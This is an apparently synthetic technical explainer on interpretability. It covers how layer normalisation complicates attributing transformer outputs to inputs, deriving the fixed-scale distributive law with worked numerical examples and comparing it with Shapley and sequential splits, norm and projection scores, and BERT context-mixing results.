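# Attributing transformer representations to inputs through layer normalisation, and how faithful the attributions are

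## Layer normalisation and the problem of dividing its output among inputs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's features. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two sub-layers: attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Before or after each sub-layer, a smaller operation called layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size.

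To explain a transformer's output, researchers often ask how much of it came from each input token or each part of the network. They answer this by tracking each input's share from one operation to the next. This is easy for sums and matrix multiplications, because applying them to a sum of parts gives the same result as applying them to each part and adding the results. Layer normalisation does not have this property, because it divides by a number that depends on all the parts together. In an ordinary transformer, every path from input to output passes through layer normalisation.

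### The formula

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation. For the vector $y$ of one token, with $d$ features $y_1, \dots, y_d$, it is

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \gamma \odot \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} + \beta$$

$$m(y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} y_k, \qquad s(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\bigl(y_k - m(y)\bigr)^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $m(y)$ is the mean of the features, and subtracting it from every feature is the centring step. The divisor $s(y)$ is their standard deviation, or scale. The gain $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are vectors with $d$ entries each, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. After training, the gain and shift are the same for every token of every text, while the mean and scale are computed separately for each vector.

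The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division defined when all features of a vector are equal; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as an example. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) puts $\epsilon$ under the root, as above, while *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) adds it to each centred feature before squaring. Since the centred features sum to zero, the second version is equivalent to adding $\epsilon^2$ under the root instead of $\epsilon$. Both are negligible for a vector of ordinary size.

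Layer normalisation computes both statistics over the features of one token, never over several tokens or texts. Batch normalisation, an older technique, standardises each feature over many training examples. The difference matters a good deal for attribution. After training, batch normalisation uses a stored mean and variance, so, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, it is a fixed linear map plus a constant, and an analyst can merge it into the neighbouring weights. An analyst can do the same with layer normalisation's centring, gain and shift, but not with its division.

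Layer normalisation can also be described geometrically, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Centring projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The division then rescales the result to length $\sqrt{d}$, so every vector ends up on the same sphere. The output therefore keeps the direction of the centred vector but not its length.

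### Why transformers contain the step

Layer normalisation is used to make training work. Ba and his co-authors wanted to reduce "covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as the weights below it change, using a method that, unlike batch normalisation, does not need large batches and can handle sequences of any length. It is still unclear whether reducing covariate shift is why normalisation helps. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* still gives it as the reason, while *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls the question debated for batch normalisation and mentions a rival explanation, that normalisation mainly makes the cost function smoother.

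Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, asked which half of the operation does the work. Their variant, RMSNorm, omits the centring and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y) = \gamma \odot \frac{y}{\mathrm{RMS}(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} y_k^2}$$

RMSNorm and layer normalisation are identical when the features of $y$ have mean zero. On a recurrent translation model, RMSNorm scored 22.4 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), against 22.6 for layer normalisation and 21.7 for no normalisation. Across all the models Zhang and Sennrich tested, it cut running time by 7% to 64%. They concluded that the rescaling matters and the centring is dispensable. Llama 2 and other later language models use RMSNorm. Dropping the centring doesn't solve the attribution problem, because the difficulty comes from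 the division, which RMSNorm keeps.

Where the step sits has changed too. The original transformer and BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, use post-norm: the network adds a sub-layer's output to its input and normalises the sum. Later models, GPT-2 among them, use pre-norm: they normalise a copy of the vector at the entrance of the sub-layer and leave the sum itself alone. With $x$ for the vector that enters a sub-layer and $F$ for the sub-layer's function, one step reads

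$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}\bigl(x + F(x)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(x)\bigr)$$

and a pre-norm model has one more normalisation at the very end, just before the prediction.

Pre-norm became the standard because it made transformers easier to train, not because of interpretability. Post-norm models need a warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a post-norm model trained to translate German into English reached a BLEU score of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. The paper's analysis traced the problem to large gradients near the output at the start of training. Pre-norm models do not have these gradients, and they trained well without warm-up in the paper's experiments. *A Survey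 of Transformers* (2021) reports a competing explanation, that post-norm models are unstable because they depend more heavily on the sub-layer outputs, which makes their output shift more, and that the gradients are not the direct cause.

### A sum goes in

In both designs the vector that enters a normalisation is already a sum of identifiable parts. Take the attention sub-layer of a post-norm model. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, and at position $i$ head $h$ forms a weighted sum over tokens: each token vector $x_j$ passes through a fixed map $f^{(h)}$ (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) and counts with a weight $\alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}$. The normalisation therefore receives

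$$y = x_i + \sum_{j}\sum_{h} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\, f^{(h)}(x_j)$$

which has one group of terms for each token. (The weights themselves depend on the tokens. An analysis of this kind takes them at the values they had for the text in question.)

In a pre-norm model the sum is longer. At each token position, it adds the token's embedding, which is its initial vector, to the outputs of all earlier sub-layers. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Each sub-layer takes a normalised copy of the total as input and adds its output to the total. Nothing rescales the total along the way, so after the last layer it is still a plain sum with one term for each component. A post-norm model normalises the total after every sub-layer, so it rescales an early contribution many times before the output.

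The plain sum is attractive because the last step of a language model is linear. A matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every word the model could produce next. Ferrando and colleagues therefore write the logits as a sum with a separate term for each attention head and feed-forward network. Their equation omits the final normalisation, and Elhage and colleagues also leave normalisation out of their main derivations, covering it in an appendix. When the final normalisation is included between the sum and the unembedding, each component's term also depends on the other components.

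### What the division does to the sum

Centring respects sums, since the mean of $a + b$ is the mean of $a$ plus the mean of $b$. The scale does not. Leaving the tiny $\epsilon$ aside,

$$s(a+b)^2 = s(a)^2 + s(b)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)$$

where $\mathrm{cov}(a,b)$ is the covariance of the two vectors over their features. So $s(a+b)$ equals $s(a) + s(b)$ only when the centred parts point in the same direction.

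For example, let $a = (3, -3, 3, -3)$ and $b = (4, 4, -4, -4)$, with every gain equal to 1 and every shift equal to 0. Both means are zero, the scales are 3 and 4, and the covariance is zero. The sum $y = (7, 1, -1, -7)$ has scale 5, not $3 + 4 = 7$. Normalising the parts separately gives $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which add up to $(2, 0, 0, -2)$. Normalising the sum gives $(1.4, 0.2, -0.2, -1.4)$.

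A part can even lower the scale. Adding $(-2, 2, -2, 2)$ to $a$ reduces the scale from 3 to 1, so any small third part in the sum comes out nearly three times as large as before, even though it has not changed.

The failure does not require specially chosen numbers, because layer normalisation is invariant to rescaling a single input, as Ba and his co-authors showed. Doubling $y$ also doubles $m(y)$ and $s(y)$, so the output stays the same, whereas an operation that preserved sums would double its output. Baroni and colleagues note that, as a result, each component in a network affects almost every component downstream of it through the scale. They therefore count normalisation among the obstacles to decomposing a model.

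### What an attribution is supposed to deliver

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution method as one that takes one output score $S(x)$ of a network and gives every input feature $x_i$ a number $R_i$, its contribution to that score. For language models, people usually want a single number per token. When explaining an internal representation, the contribution of each input or component is a vector, called its contribution vector. In methods that distribute the score backwards from the output over the neurons of each layer in turn, the contribution is called relevance.

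Conservation requires the shares to add up to the output, $\sum_i R_i = S(x)$. Many methods use a relative version, completeness, in which the shares add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$ for some baseline input $\bar{x}$ that represents the absence of information. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, without a baseline, a method cannot satisfy completeness and also be sensitive, which means giving nothing to features on which the function does not depend. For example, no feature influences a nonzero constant function, so sensitivity requires every share to be zero, but the shares would also have to sum to the constant. Layer normalisation adds such a constant, the shift $\beta$, which does not depend on the input.

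An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. The usual test is to change something and look at the output. Ancona and colleagues warn against judging faithfulness by eye, because people prefer explanations that match their expectations, and the network may have worked differently.

Conservation does not guarantee faithfulness, because shares can add up to the whole output without each one predicting how the output would change if its input were removed. Ancona and colleagues define a property, Sensitivity-$n$, that includes both standards as special cases. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, their shares add up to the change in the output when those features are removed. With $n = 1$ this is the removal standard for single features, and with $n$ equal to the total number of features it is completeness. One number per feature cannot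 fully record how features interact, and they prove that the five methods they compare satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

The two standards can disagree, as Ancona and colleagues' example with handwritten digits shows. Occlusion scores each pixel by the effect of blanking it alone, so it meets the removal standard by construction. Integrated Gradients averages gradients on the way from a baseline to the input and satisfies completeness. When Ancona and colleagues blanked pixels one after another in order of importance, occlusion's choices changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels those of Integrated Gradients had the larger effect, so which method looks more faithful depends on how many pixels are blanked.

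Layer normalisation produces the same conflict by itself, with two inputs and no other non-linearity. In the four-feature case, taking away $b$ changes the output by $(0.4, 1.2, -1.2, -0.4)$, and taking away $a$ changes it by $(0.4, -0.8, 0.8, -0.4)$. These changes add up to $(0.8, 0.4, -0.4, -0.8)$, which is not the output. No split can meet both standards here. And if one asks only for conservation, there are too many splits:

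| How the output is divided | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise $a$ alone; $b$ gets the rest | $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | $(0.4, 1.2, -1.2, -0.4)$ |
| Normalise $b$ alone; $a$ gets the rest | $(0.4, -0.8, 0.8, -0.4)$ | $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ |
| Divide both by the observed scale, 5 | $(0.6, -0.6, 0.6, -0.6)$ | $(0.8, 0.8, -0.8, -0.8)$ |

Every row sums to $(1.4, 0.2, -0.2, -1.4)$. The first two rows depend on which part comes first, but the network does not define an order. The last row, the fixed-scale split, treats the parts alike, and most researchers use it. It does not match the effect of removing either part. For $b$, it gives twice the true change in the first feature and two thirds of the true change in the second.

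Researchers use two kinds of test to investigate how large such errors are in real models. Input-deletion tests remove or restore tokens in order of attributed importance and track the model's output. Component tests subtract one component's vector, such as an attention head's output, from the final residual stream and recompute the last normalisation. They then compare the resulting change, called the component's direct effect, with the share that the attribution gave the component.

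## The exact split of a normalised vector when the scale is held fixed

The fixed-scale split in the last row of that table works for any vector and any number of parts, which takes only a few lines to prove. Kobayashi and colleagues derived it for models such as BERT and called it the "distributive law" of layer normalisation because, with the scale fixed, one can normalise each part separately and add up the results.

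### Deriving the distributive law

Let $y = \sum_j y_j$, and write $y_{j,k}$ for feature $k$ of part $j$. The mean of the total is then the sum of the means of the parts:

$$m(y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k \sum_j y_{j,k} = \sum_j \frac{1}{d}\sum_k y_{j,k} = \sum_j m(y_j)$$

The middle step only swaps the order of two finite sums. This is the linearity of the mean, and the whole result rests on it: whatever the centring step subtracts from the total, one can trace back to the parts it came from. Substituting both sums into the formula for layer normalisation gives

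$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sum_j y_j - \sum_j m(y_j)}{s(y)} + \beta = \sum_j \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} + \beta$$

For a given vector, $s(y)$ is a single number, and dividing a sum by a number is the same as dividing each term. Multiplication by the gain works the same way. Hence

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \gamma \odot \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)}$$

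The subscript in $g_y$ indicates that the function divides $y_j$ by the scale of the total, $s(y)$, after centring it with its own mean. The derivation never splits $s(y)$, so it doesn't matter that the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. The small constant $\epsilon$ is part of $s(y)$, so it doesn't affect whether the split is exact.

The shift $\beta$ appears once and doesn't belong to any part. Assigning $\beta/n$ to each of $n$ parts would keep the sum correct, but a part's share would then depend on how many parts the rest was divided into. Kobayashi and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of their measurements.

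The same result has a compact matrix form, which *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) uses:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{1}{s(y)}\,\Gamma C\, y + \beta, \qquad C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The centring matrix $C$ has $(d-1)/d$ on the diagonal and $-1/d$ elsewhere. With four features, the first entry of $Cy$ is $\tfrac{3}{4}y_1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(y_2 + y_3 + y_4)$, which equals $y_1 - m(y)$.

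Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, describes layer normalisation as a linear projection, then a nonlinear scaling, then an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). In the matrix form, $C$ is the projection, $1/s(y)$ is the scaling factor, and the gain and shift make up the affine map. The matrix $\Gamma C$ is fixed after training. The only nonlinearity is in the scalar $1/s(y)$, so treating it as a constant makes the whole operation affine.

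For RMSNorm, the version without centring, the law is simpler still:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y) = \sum_j \gamma \odot \frac{y_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(y)}$$

RMSNorm subtracts no mean and adds no shift, so the parts sum to the whole output. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) needed this version to extend the method to the Llama and Qwen families, because earlier derivations covered only masked language models like BERT.

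### The split in an attention block

In a post-norm model the vector $y$ that reaches the normalisation after attention is the token's old vector $x_i$ plus everything the heads gathered. The distributive law turns the block's output $\tilde{x}_i$ into

$$\tilde{x}_i = g_y(x_i) + \sum_j g_y\Bigl(\sum_h \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j)\Bigr) + \beta$$

Token $i$ enters this sum twice, through the residual connection and through its attention to itself. Kobayashi and colleagues add the two terms to get its contribution vector. Every other token has one term. An analyst who wants more detail can use a separate term for each head's vector from each token, and the law still applies.

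This split holds both the scale and the attention weights at their observed values, although the network computes them from the tokens whose contributions the analyst wants to separate.

Constants can also be assigned in more than one way. The map $f^{(h)}$ includes a bias vector that doesn't depend on the token, and since one head's weights sum to 1, its total contribution is the same whatever the head attends to. The formula above divides this contribution among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) instead collects all such constants in a separate bias term.

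Pre-norm models such as GPT-2 reverse the order. The block normalises each $x_j$ separately before attention mixes the results, so the output is $x_i + \sum_j\sum_h \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(\mathrm{LN}(x_j))$. Because no normalisation acts on the sum over tokens, an analyst can separate the contributions of the block's input vectors without the law. The law is still needed to split each $x_j$ into the embedding and earlier sub-layer outputs that make it up, and to split the input to the final normalisation in the same way.

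### A worked example

Take four features, with every gain equal to 1 and every shift equal to 0, and let

$$y_a = (4, 0, 0, 0), \qquad y_b = (0, 2, 0, -2), \qquad y = y_a + y_b = (4, 2, 0, -2)$$

The mean of $y$ is 1, so the centred vector is $(3, 1, -1, -3)$. The mean of its squared entries is $(9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5$, so the scale is $s(y) = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$. The normalised output is $(1.342, 0.447, -0.447, -1.342)$.

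Now for the parts. The mean of $y_a$ is 1 and the mean of $y_b$ is 0, so

$$g_y(y_a) = \frac{(3, -1, -1, -1)}{2.236} = (1.342, -0.447, -0.447, -0.447)$$

$$g_y(y_b) = \frac{(0, 2, 0, -2)}{2.236} = (0, 0.894, 0, -0.894)$$

Adding them feature by feature gives the output: $1.342$, $-0.447 + 0.894 = 0.447$, $-0.447$, and $-0.447 - 0.894 \approx -1.342$. The last sum differs from $-1.341$ only because the terms shown are rounded.

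$y_a$ contributes to the last three features even though it is zero there, because its large first feature raises the mean, which centring subtracts from every feature. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so each part contributes only to the features where it is nonzero. The root mean square of $y$ is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.449$, and the shares are $(1.633, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.816, 0, -0.816)$.

### In what sense the split is exact

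Kobayashi and colleagues say their decomposition holds "without any approximation". *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) uses the same formula and calls it approximate. Both descriptions are right, because they refer to different things.

The sum is exact for every vector and every way of splitting it into parts, however large the parts are. Mickus and colleagues checked a related split on BERT, carried through the whole network, and the terms added up to the model's actual output vectors to within $10^{-7}$, which is rounding error.

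The separation between the parts is not exact. Each part's share is its own centred vector divided by a number that the other parts helped to set. One can see this by comparing the share with what the part would give if normalised alone:

$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{s(y_j)}{s(y)}\,\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(y_j) - \beta\bigr)$$

In the example, $y_a$ has a scale of 1.732 by itself, so its share is its separately normalised vector multiplied by $1.732/2.236 = 0.775$. If the other part doubles to $2y_b$, the total scale rises to 3.317 and the share of $y_a$ falls to $(0.905, -0.302, -0.302, -0.302)$. This share is about a third smaller than before, although $y_a$ itself has not changed. The split does not attribute this reduction to $y_b$, even though the change in $y_b$ caused it.

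Yamamoto and colleagues considered this coupling in a study of how models learn left from right. They trained small image and text encoders on one-dimensional images of ten pixels. In the first attention layer of the image encoder, each pixel's vector is the sum of a token embedding (what is there) and a positional embedding (where it is), and normalisation acts on that sum. With the scale fixed, the normalised vector splits into a token part, a position part and the shift. An attention score multiplies two such vectors, so it splits into nine terms. The three terms containing the position part of the pixel receiving attention sloped steadily across the image, which favours objects on one side. Yamamoto and colleagues had found the same slope in a model without normalisation, where the split doesn't require a fixed scale. The agreement is encouraging, but they treat it as preliminary and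 leave thorough validation to later work.

Mickus and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own equation. Its terms are not independent, because the scaling factors depend on the size of earlier representations. Later papers don't always repeat this caveat. In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) write that "a layer norm is a linear map" when explaining why these decompositions work. Apart from the shift, this is true only if one treats the scale as a constant.

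### Other splits with the same sum

As the earlier table showed, a correct sum is little evidence for a split, because adding any vector to the share of $y_a$ and subtracting it from the share of $y_b$ leaves the total unchanged. Several proposed splits differ in just this way.

Mickus and colleagues also divide by the observed scale, but they put the mean in the bias term with the other constants instead of assigning it to the parts. In the example, $y_a$ becomes $(1.789, 0, 0, 0)$, and a term of $-0.447$ in every feature is not attributed to any part. The split therefore depends on how the mean is handled, even when the scale is held fixed.

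Another approach, which produced the first two rows of the earlier table, adds the parts one at a time and credits each part with the change it causes. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) calls this a sequential decomposition and removes its dependence on the order by averaging over all orders. The average is a form of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

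Two parts have two possible orders. If $y_a$ comes first, it gets its separately normalised vector, $(1.732, -0.577, -0.577, -0.577)$. If it comes second, it gets what remains after normalising $y_b$ alone, $(1.342, -0.967, -0.447, 0.073)$. The last row below gives the average of these two vectors.

| How the output is divided | Share of $y_a$ | Share of $y_b$ | Assigned to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
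| Scale fixed, each part centred | $(1.342, -0.447, -0.447, -0.447)$ | $(0, 0.894, 0, -0.894)$ | nothing |
| Scale fixed, mean kept apart | $(1.789, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0.894, 0, -0.894)$ | $-0.447$ in each feature |
| Average over both orders | $(1.537, -0.772, -0.512, -0.252)$ | $(-0.195, 1.219, 0.065, -1.089)$ | nothing |

All three rows sum to the output. In the last row, $y_b$ gets a negative share of the first feature, even though its value there and its mean are both zero. This is because $y_b$ makes the total larger, which shrinks the contribution of $y_a$ to that feature through the scale. The fixed-scale rows leave this effect out of the share of $y_b$.

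*TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses a sequential split without averaging to divide the probability of a word among the components of a network. It converts the state after each sub-layer into a probability with a probe function, credits the sub-layer with the change, and gives the final normalisation its own term. The paper proves that the terms sum exactly to the model's final probability. They would do so with any function in place of the probe, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to trust the individual terms.

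The case for the averaged version as the principled choice depends on accepting several axioms together, because the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies them all. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that for any two of the three axioms it considers, some other rule satisfies those two and violates the third. The paper also finds the Shapley value hard to interpret for non-additive models, and normalisation is not additive. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a simple example of the ambiguity, using the product $x_1x_2x_3$ where all three values are 1. The Shapley value gives each variable a third. Another method gives everything to the third variable, but its attributions also sum correctly, and it satisfies the two other conditions that an earlier paper had claimed were enough to single out the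 Shapley value.

The same paper warns against applying the rule layer by layer, because the result then depends on how the network arranges the calculation. Computing the product in two steps can give $x_1$ a half and each of the others a quarter. Attribution through normalisation similarly depends on how the parts are grouped. Splitting $y_b$ into $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, -2)$ and averaging over the six orders of the three parts changes $y_a$'s share of the second feature from $-0.772$ to $-0.888$, though neither $y_a$ nor the total has changed.

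The fixed-scale split avoids this defect. Since $g_y(u + v) = g_y(u) + g_y(v)$, the share of a group is always the sum of the shares of its members, and subdividing $y_b$ does not change the share of $y_a$. The split also takes far less computation because it needs only one scale, whereas an exact average over orders for $n$ parts needs the normalised sum of all $2^n$ subsets. These are good practical reasons to prefer it, and they probably explain its popularity better than its exactness does, as the alternatives are also exact.

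Contextual decomposition follows two parts of an input, a chosen phrase and everything else, through a recurrent network. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) extended it to a network with layer normalisation. This required a new rule, because the two parts can interact during normalisation. The rule allows no information from the rest of the input into the phrase's share. Read strictly, it rules out dividing both parts by the same observed scale, because each share would then depend on both parts.

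### From contribution vectors to scores

A contribution vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, and people usually want one number. Kobayashi and colleagues take its length, the norm $\lVert g_y(y_j)\rVert$. The alternative is to choose a direction $w$ that matters for the output and project the vector onto it:

$$w^{\top}\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j w^{\top} g_y(y_j) + w^{\top}\beta, \qquad w^{\top} g_y(y_j) = \frac{1}{s(y)}\,(C\,\Gamma w)^{\top} y_j$$

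The natural choice for $w$ at the end of a language model is the row of the unembedding matrix for a particular word. The projections then add up to that word's logit, apart from the constant term. *DePass* (2025) scores its components this way, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) likewise describes direct logit attribution as the projection of each component's output onto the target word's unembedding direction.

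In the second equation, $C\,\Gamma w$ and the scale $s(y)$ are the same for all parts of a vector, so leaving out the scale does not change the ranking of the parts or the ratios between their scores. This is also true of norms. The observed scale matters when the scores have to be in the units of the output, or when someone compares contributions across tokens or texts, whose scales differ.

Norms and projections measure different things, so they can rank the terms differently. In the worked example, $g_y(y_a)$ has norm 1.549 and $g_y(y_b)$ has norm 1.265, so $y_a$ looks more important. But $y_b$ contributes twice as much to the fourth feature, $-0.894$ against $-0.447$.

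The disagreement is worst when parts cancel. Take three parts, $p = (6, -6, 0, 0)$, $q = (-6, 6, 0, 0)$ and $r = (2, 2, -2, -2)$. The first two cancel, so the total is $r$, and its scale is 2. The contribution vectors have norms of 4.243, 4.243 and 2, so $p$ and $q$ account for 81% of the summed norms, although the output $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ is the contribution of $r$ alone. Projecting onto the first feature gives $3$, $-3$ and $1$, so the cancellation is visible. Grouping $p$ and $q$ into a single part gives that part a norm of zero. Norm scores therefore depend on how the parts are grouped, even though the underlying vectors do not. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure of context mixing adds the vectors of all the other tokens before taking the norm, so it excludes whatever cancels among those tokens.

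Mickus and colleagues project onto the output vector $e$ itself. For a term $t$ their score is $e^{\top}t / \lVert e\rVert^2$, and the scores of all the terms sum to 1. When the gain is 1 and the shift is 0, this has a simple meaning:

$$\frac{e^{\top} g_y(y_j)}{\lVert e\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(y_j, y)}{s(y)^2}$$

This score is the fraction of the total's variance that the part supplies. In the worked example it is $3/5$ for $y_a$ and $2/5$ for $y_b$. In the cancelling example it is 0 for $p$ and $q$ and 1 for $r$. Moving the mean into a separate term leaves the score unchanged, because the output is then perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, but raises the norm of the share of $y_a$ from 1.549 to 1.789. With trained gains this no longer holds in general, and the score can depend on which term holds the constants. In BERT, the bias term of Mickus and colleagues, which holds the means as well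 as the learned constants, made up as much as 23% of the final output by this score.

A projection can be negative, which is often what one needs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* distinguishes signed token scores, which show whether a token pushed a prediction up or down, from the scores of a method called IFR, which are never negative and don't depend on the word being predicted. Norms have the same two limitations, so they can measure how much of a vector came from each source but not whether a token counted for or against a given answer.

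Mickus and Vázquez tested whether either kind of score tracks translation quality. They trained translation models on four sets of language pairs, ranging from only Russian-to-English to a broad multilingual mix, and repeated the Russian-to-English training with three random seeds. For each term of a fixed-scale decomposition, they measured its norm relative to the whole vector and the cosine of the angle between the term and that vector. These indicators correlated well with translation quality over a whole test corpus but were much less informative about single sentences. The variation between runs on the same task could exceed the variation between models trained on different tasks. Their decompositions run through entire networks, and one also replaces the feed-forward layers with local linear approximations, so the experiment doesn't show how much normalisation contributes to these problems.

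## What the gain and shift parameters do to the contributions

In the worked examples so far, every gain was 1 and every shift was 0. In trained models, the gains differ between features, which changes the relative sizes of the contributions. The shift adds a constant that doesn't come from any input, so an analyst has to decide how to handle it.

### How the gain changes relative size

As noted earlier, the scale cancels when an analyst compares contributions to the same vector:

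$$\frac{\lVert g_y(y_a)\rVert}{\lVert g_y(y_b)\rVert} = \frac{\lVert \Gamma C y_a\rVert}{\lVert \Gamma C y_b\rVert}$$

Only the centring $C$ and the gain $\Gamma$ can therefore make this ratio differ from the ratio of the original lengths. A gain with the same value in every feature would drop out too. To see what an uneven gain does, write $c_j = C y_j$ for a centred part, with entries $c_{j,k}$. Then

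$$\frac{\lVert \Gamma c_j\rVert^2}{\lVert c_j\rVert^2} = \sum_k \gamma_k^2\, \frac{c_{j,k}^2}{\lVert c_j\rVert^2}$$

The right-hand side is an average of the squared gains, weighted by the share of the part's squared length in each feature. A part shrinks relative to the others if most of its squared length lies in features with small gains.

In the worked example, $y_a = (4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $y_b = (0, 2, 0, -2)$ have lengths 4 and 2.828, so $y_b$ starts with 41% of the summed norms. Centring shortens $y_a$ and leaves $y_b$ alone, which raises the share of $y_b$ to 45%. Now let the gain be $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$. The contribution vectors become

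$$g_y(y_a) = (2.683, -0.447, -0.447, -0.224), \qquad g_y(y_b) = (0, 0.894, 0, -0.447)$$

with norms 2.766 and 1, and the share of $y_b$ falls to 27%. The reversed gain $(0.5, 1, 1, 2)$ would raise it to 61%.

Using only four features exaggerates the effect of centring. Subtracting the mean removes $d\,m(y_j)^2$ from a part's squared length. For a vector pointing in a random direction, this is on average $1/d$ of the squared length, which is a quarter with four features but 1/768 in BERT-base, the standard version of BERT. Centring removes much more than this only if the vector's features share a common offset.

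### How much context a normalised vector contains

In their 2021 study, Kobayashi and colleagues used the distributive law to measure how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. They added up the contribution vectors of all the other tokens to get $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \mathrm{context}}$. The contribution vector of token $i$ itself is $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}$. The context-mixing ratio is

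$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \mathrm{context}}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \mathrm{context}}\rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

They computed it for every token in every attention block of BERT models of several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design and a revised training procedure. The main data were 992 Wikipedia passages with an average length of 122 tokens, some of them masked as in BERT's training. To see what each component does, they compared five versions of the ratio, two based on attention weights and three on vector norms:

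| What the analysis includes | Mean ratio, BERT-base | Mean ratio, RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, by weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, by norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention by weights, residual connection assumed to count equally | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention and residual connection, by norms | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention, residual connection and normalisation, by norms | 18.8% | 16.2% |

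Most of the drop comes from the residual connection, which passes on a much longer vector than attention adds. Kobayashi and his co-authors explain this partly by the matrices inside attention, which they estimate shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. However, they estimate that the corresponding matrices in RoBERTa-base stretch a typical vector to 1.30 times its length, yet RoBERTa-base's ratio is no higher than BERT-base's. Their other explanation is that attention gives large weights to tokens whose transformed vectors are short.

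Including normalisation lowers the mean by a further 3.5 points in BERT-base and 3.4 in RoBERTa-base. In BERT-base, the context vector's length falls by a fifth relative to that of the token's own part, from about 0.29 times to about 0.23 times. The result is stable for BERT-base. Over the 25 seeds, the mean falls from 21.9% to 17.5%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 points, and on three other datasets it falls by about 4 points.

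The size of the effect varies widely between models, though. Normalisation lowers the mean ratio by 4.2 points in BERT-large, but by only 0.5 in BERT-tiny, the smallest model, and 0.1 in RoBERTa-large. It also doesn't lower the ratio for every token. In RoBERTa-base, the highest ratio of any token rises from 69.9% to 73.4%, so at least one token ends up with a larger share of context.

Including normalisation in the analysis also changes which tokens appear to take in the most context. When it is left out, the ratio in BERT-base has a rank correlation of $-0.84$ with a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word), so rare words appear to keep more of their own information. Including it weakens the correlation to $-0.54$. In BERT-small, the correlation changes sign, from $-0.22$ to $0.19$.

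Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to the gain, which they suggest shrinks the vector from attention relative to the residual vector. Their comparison doesn't isolate the gain, because the last row of the table adds centring and gain together. A run with every gain set to 1 would have separated the two effects.

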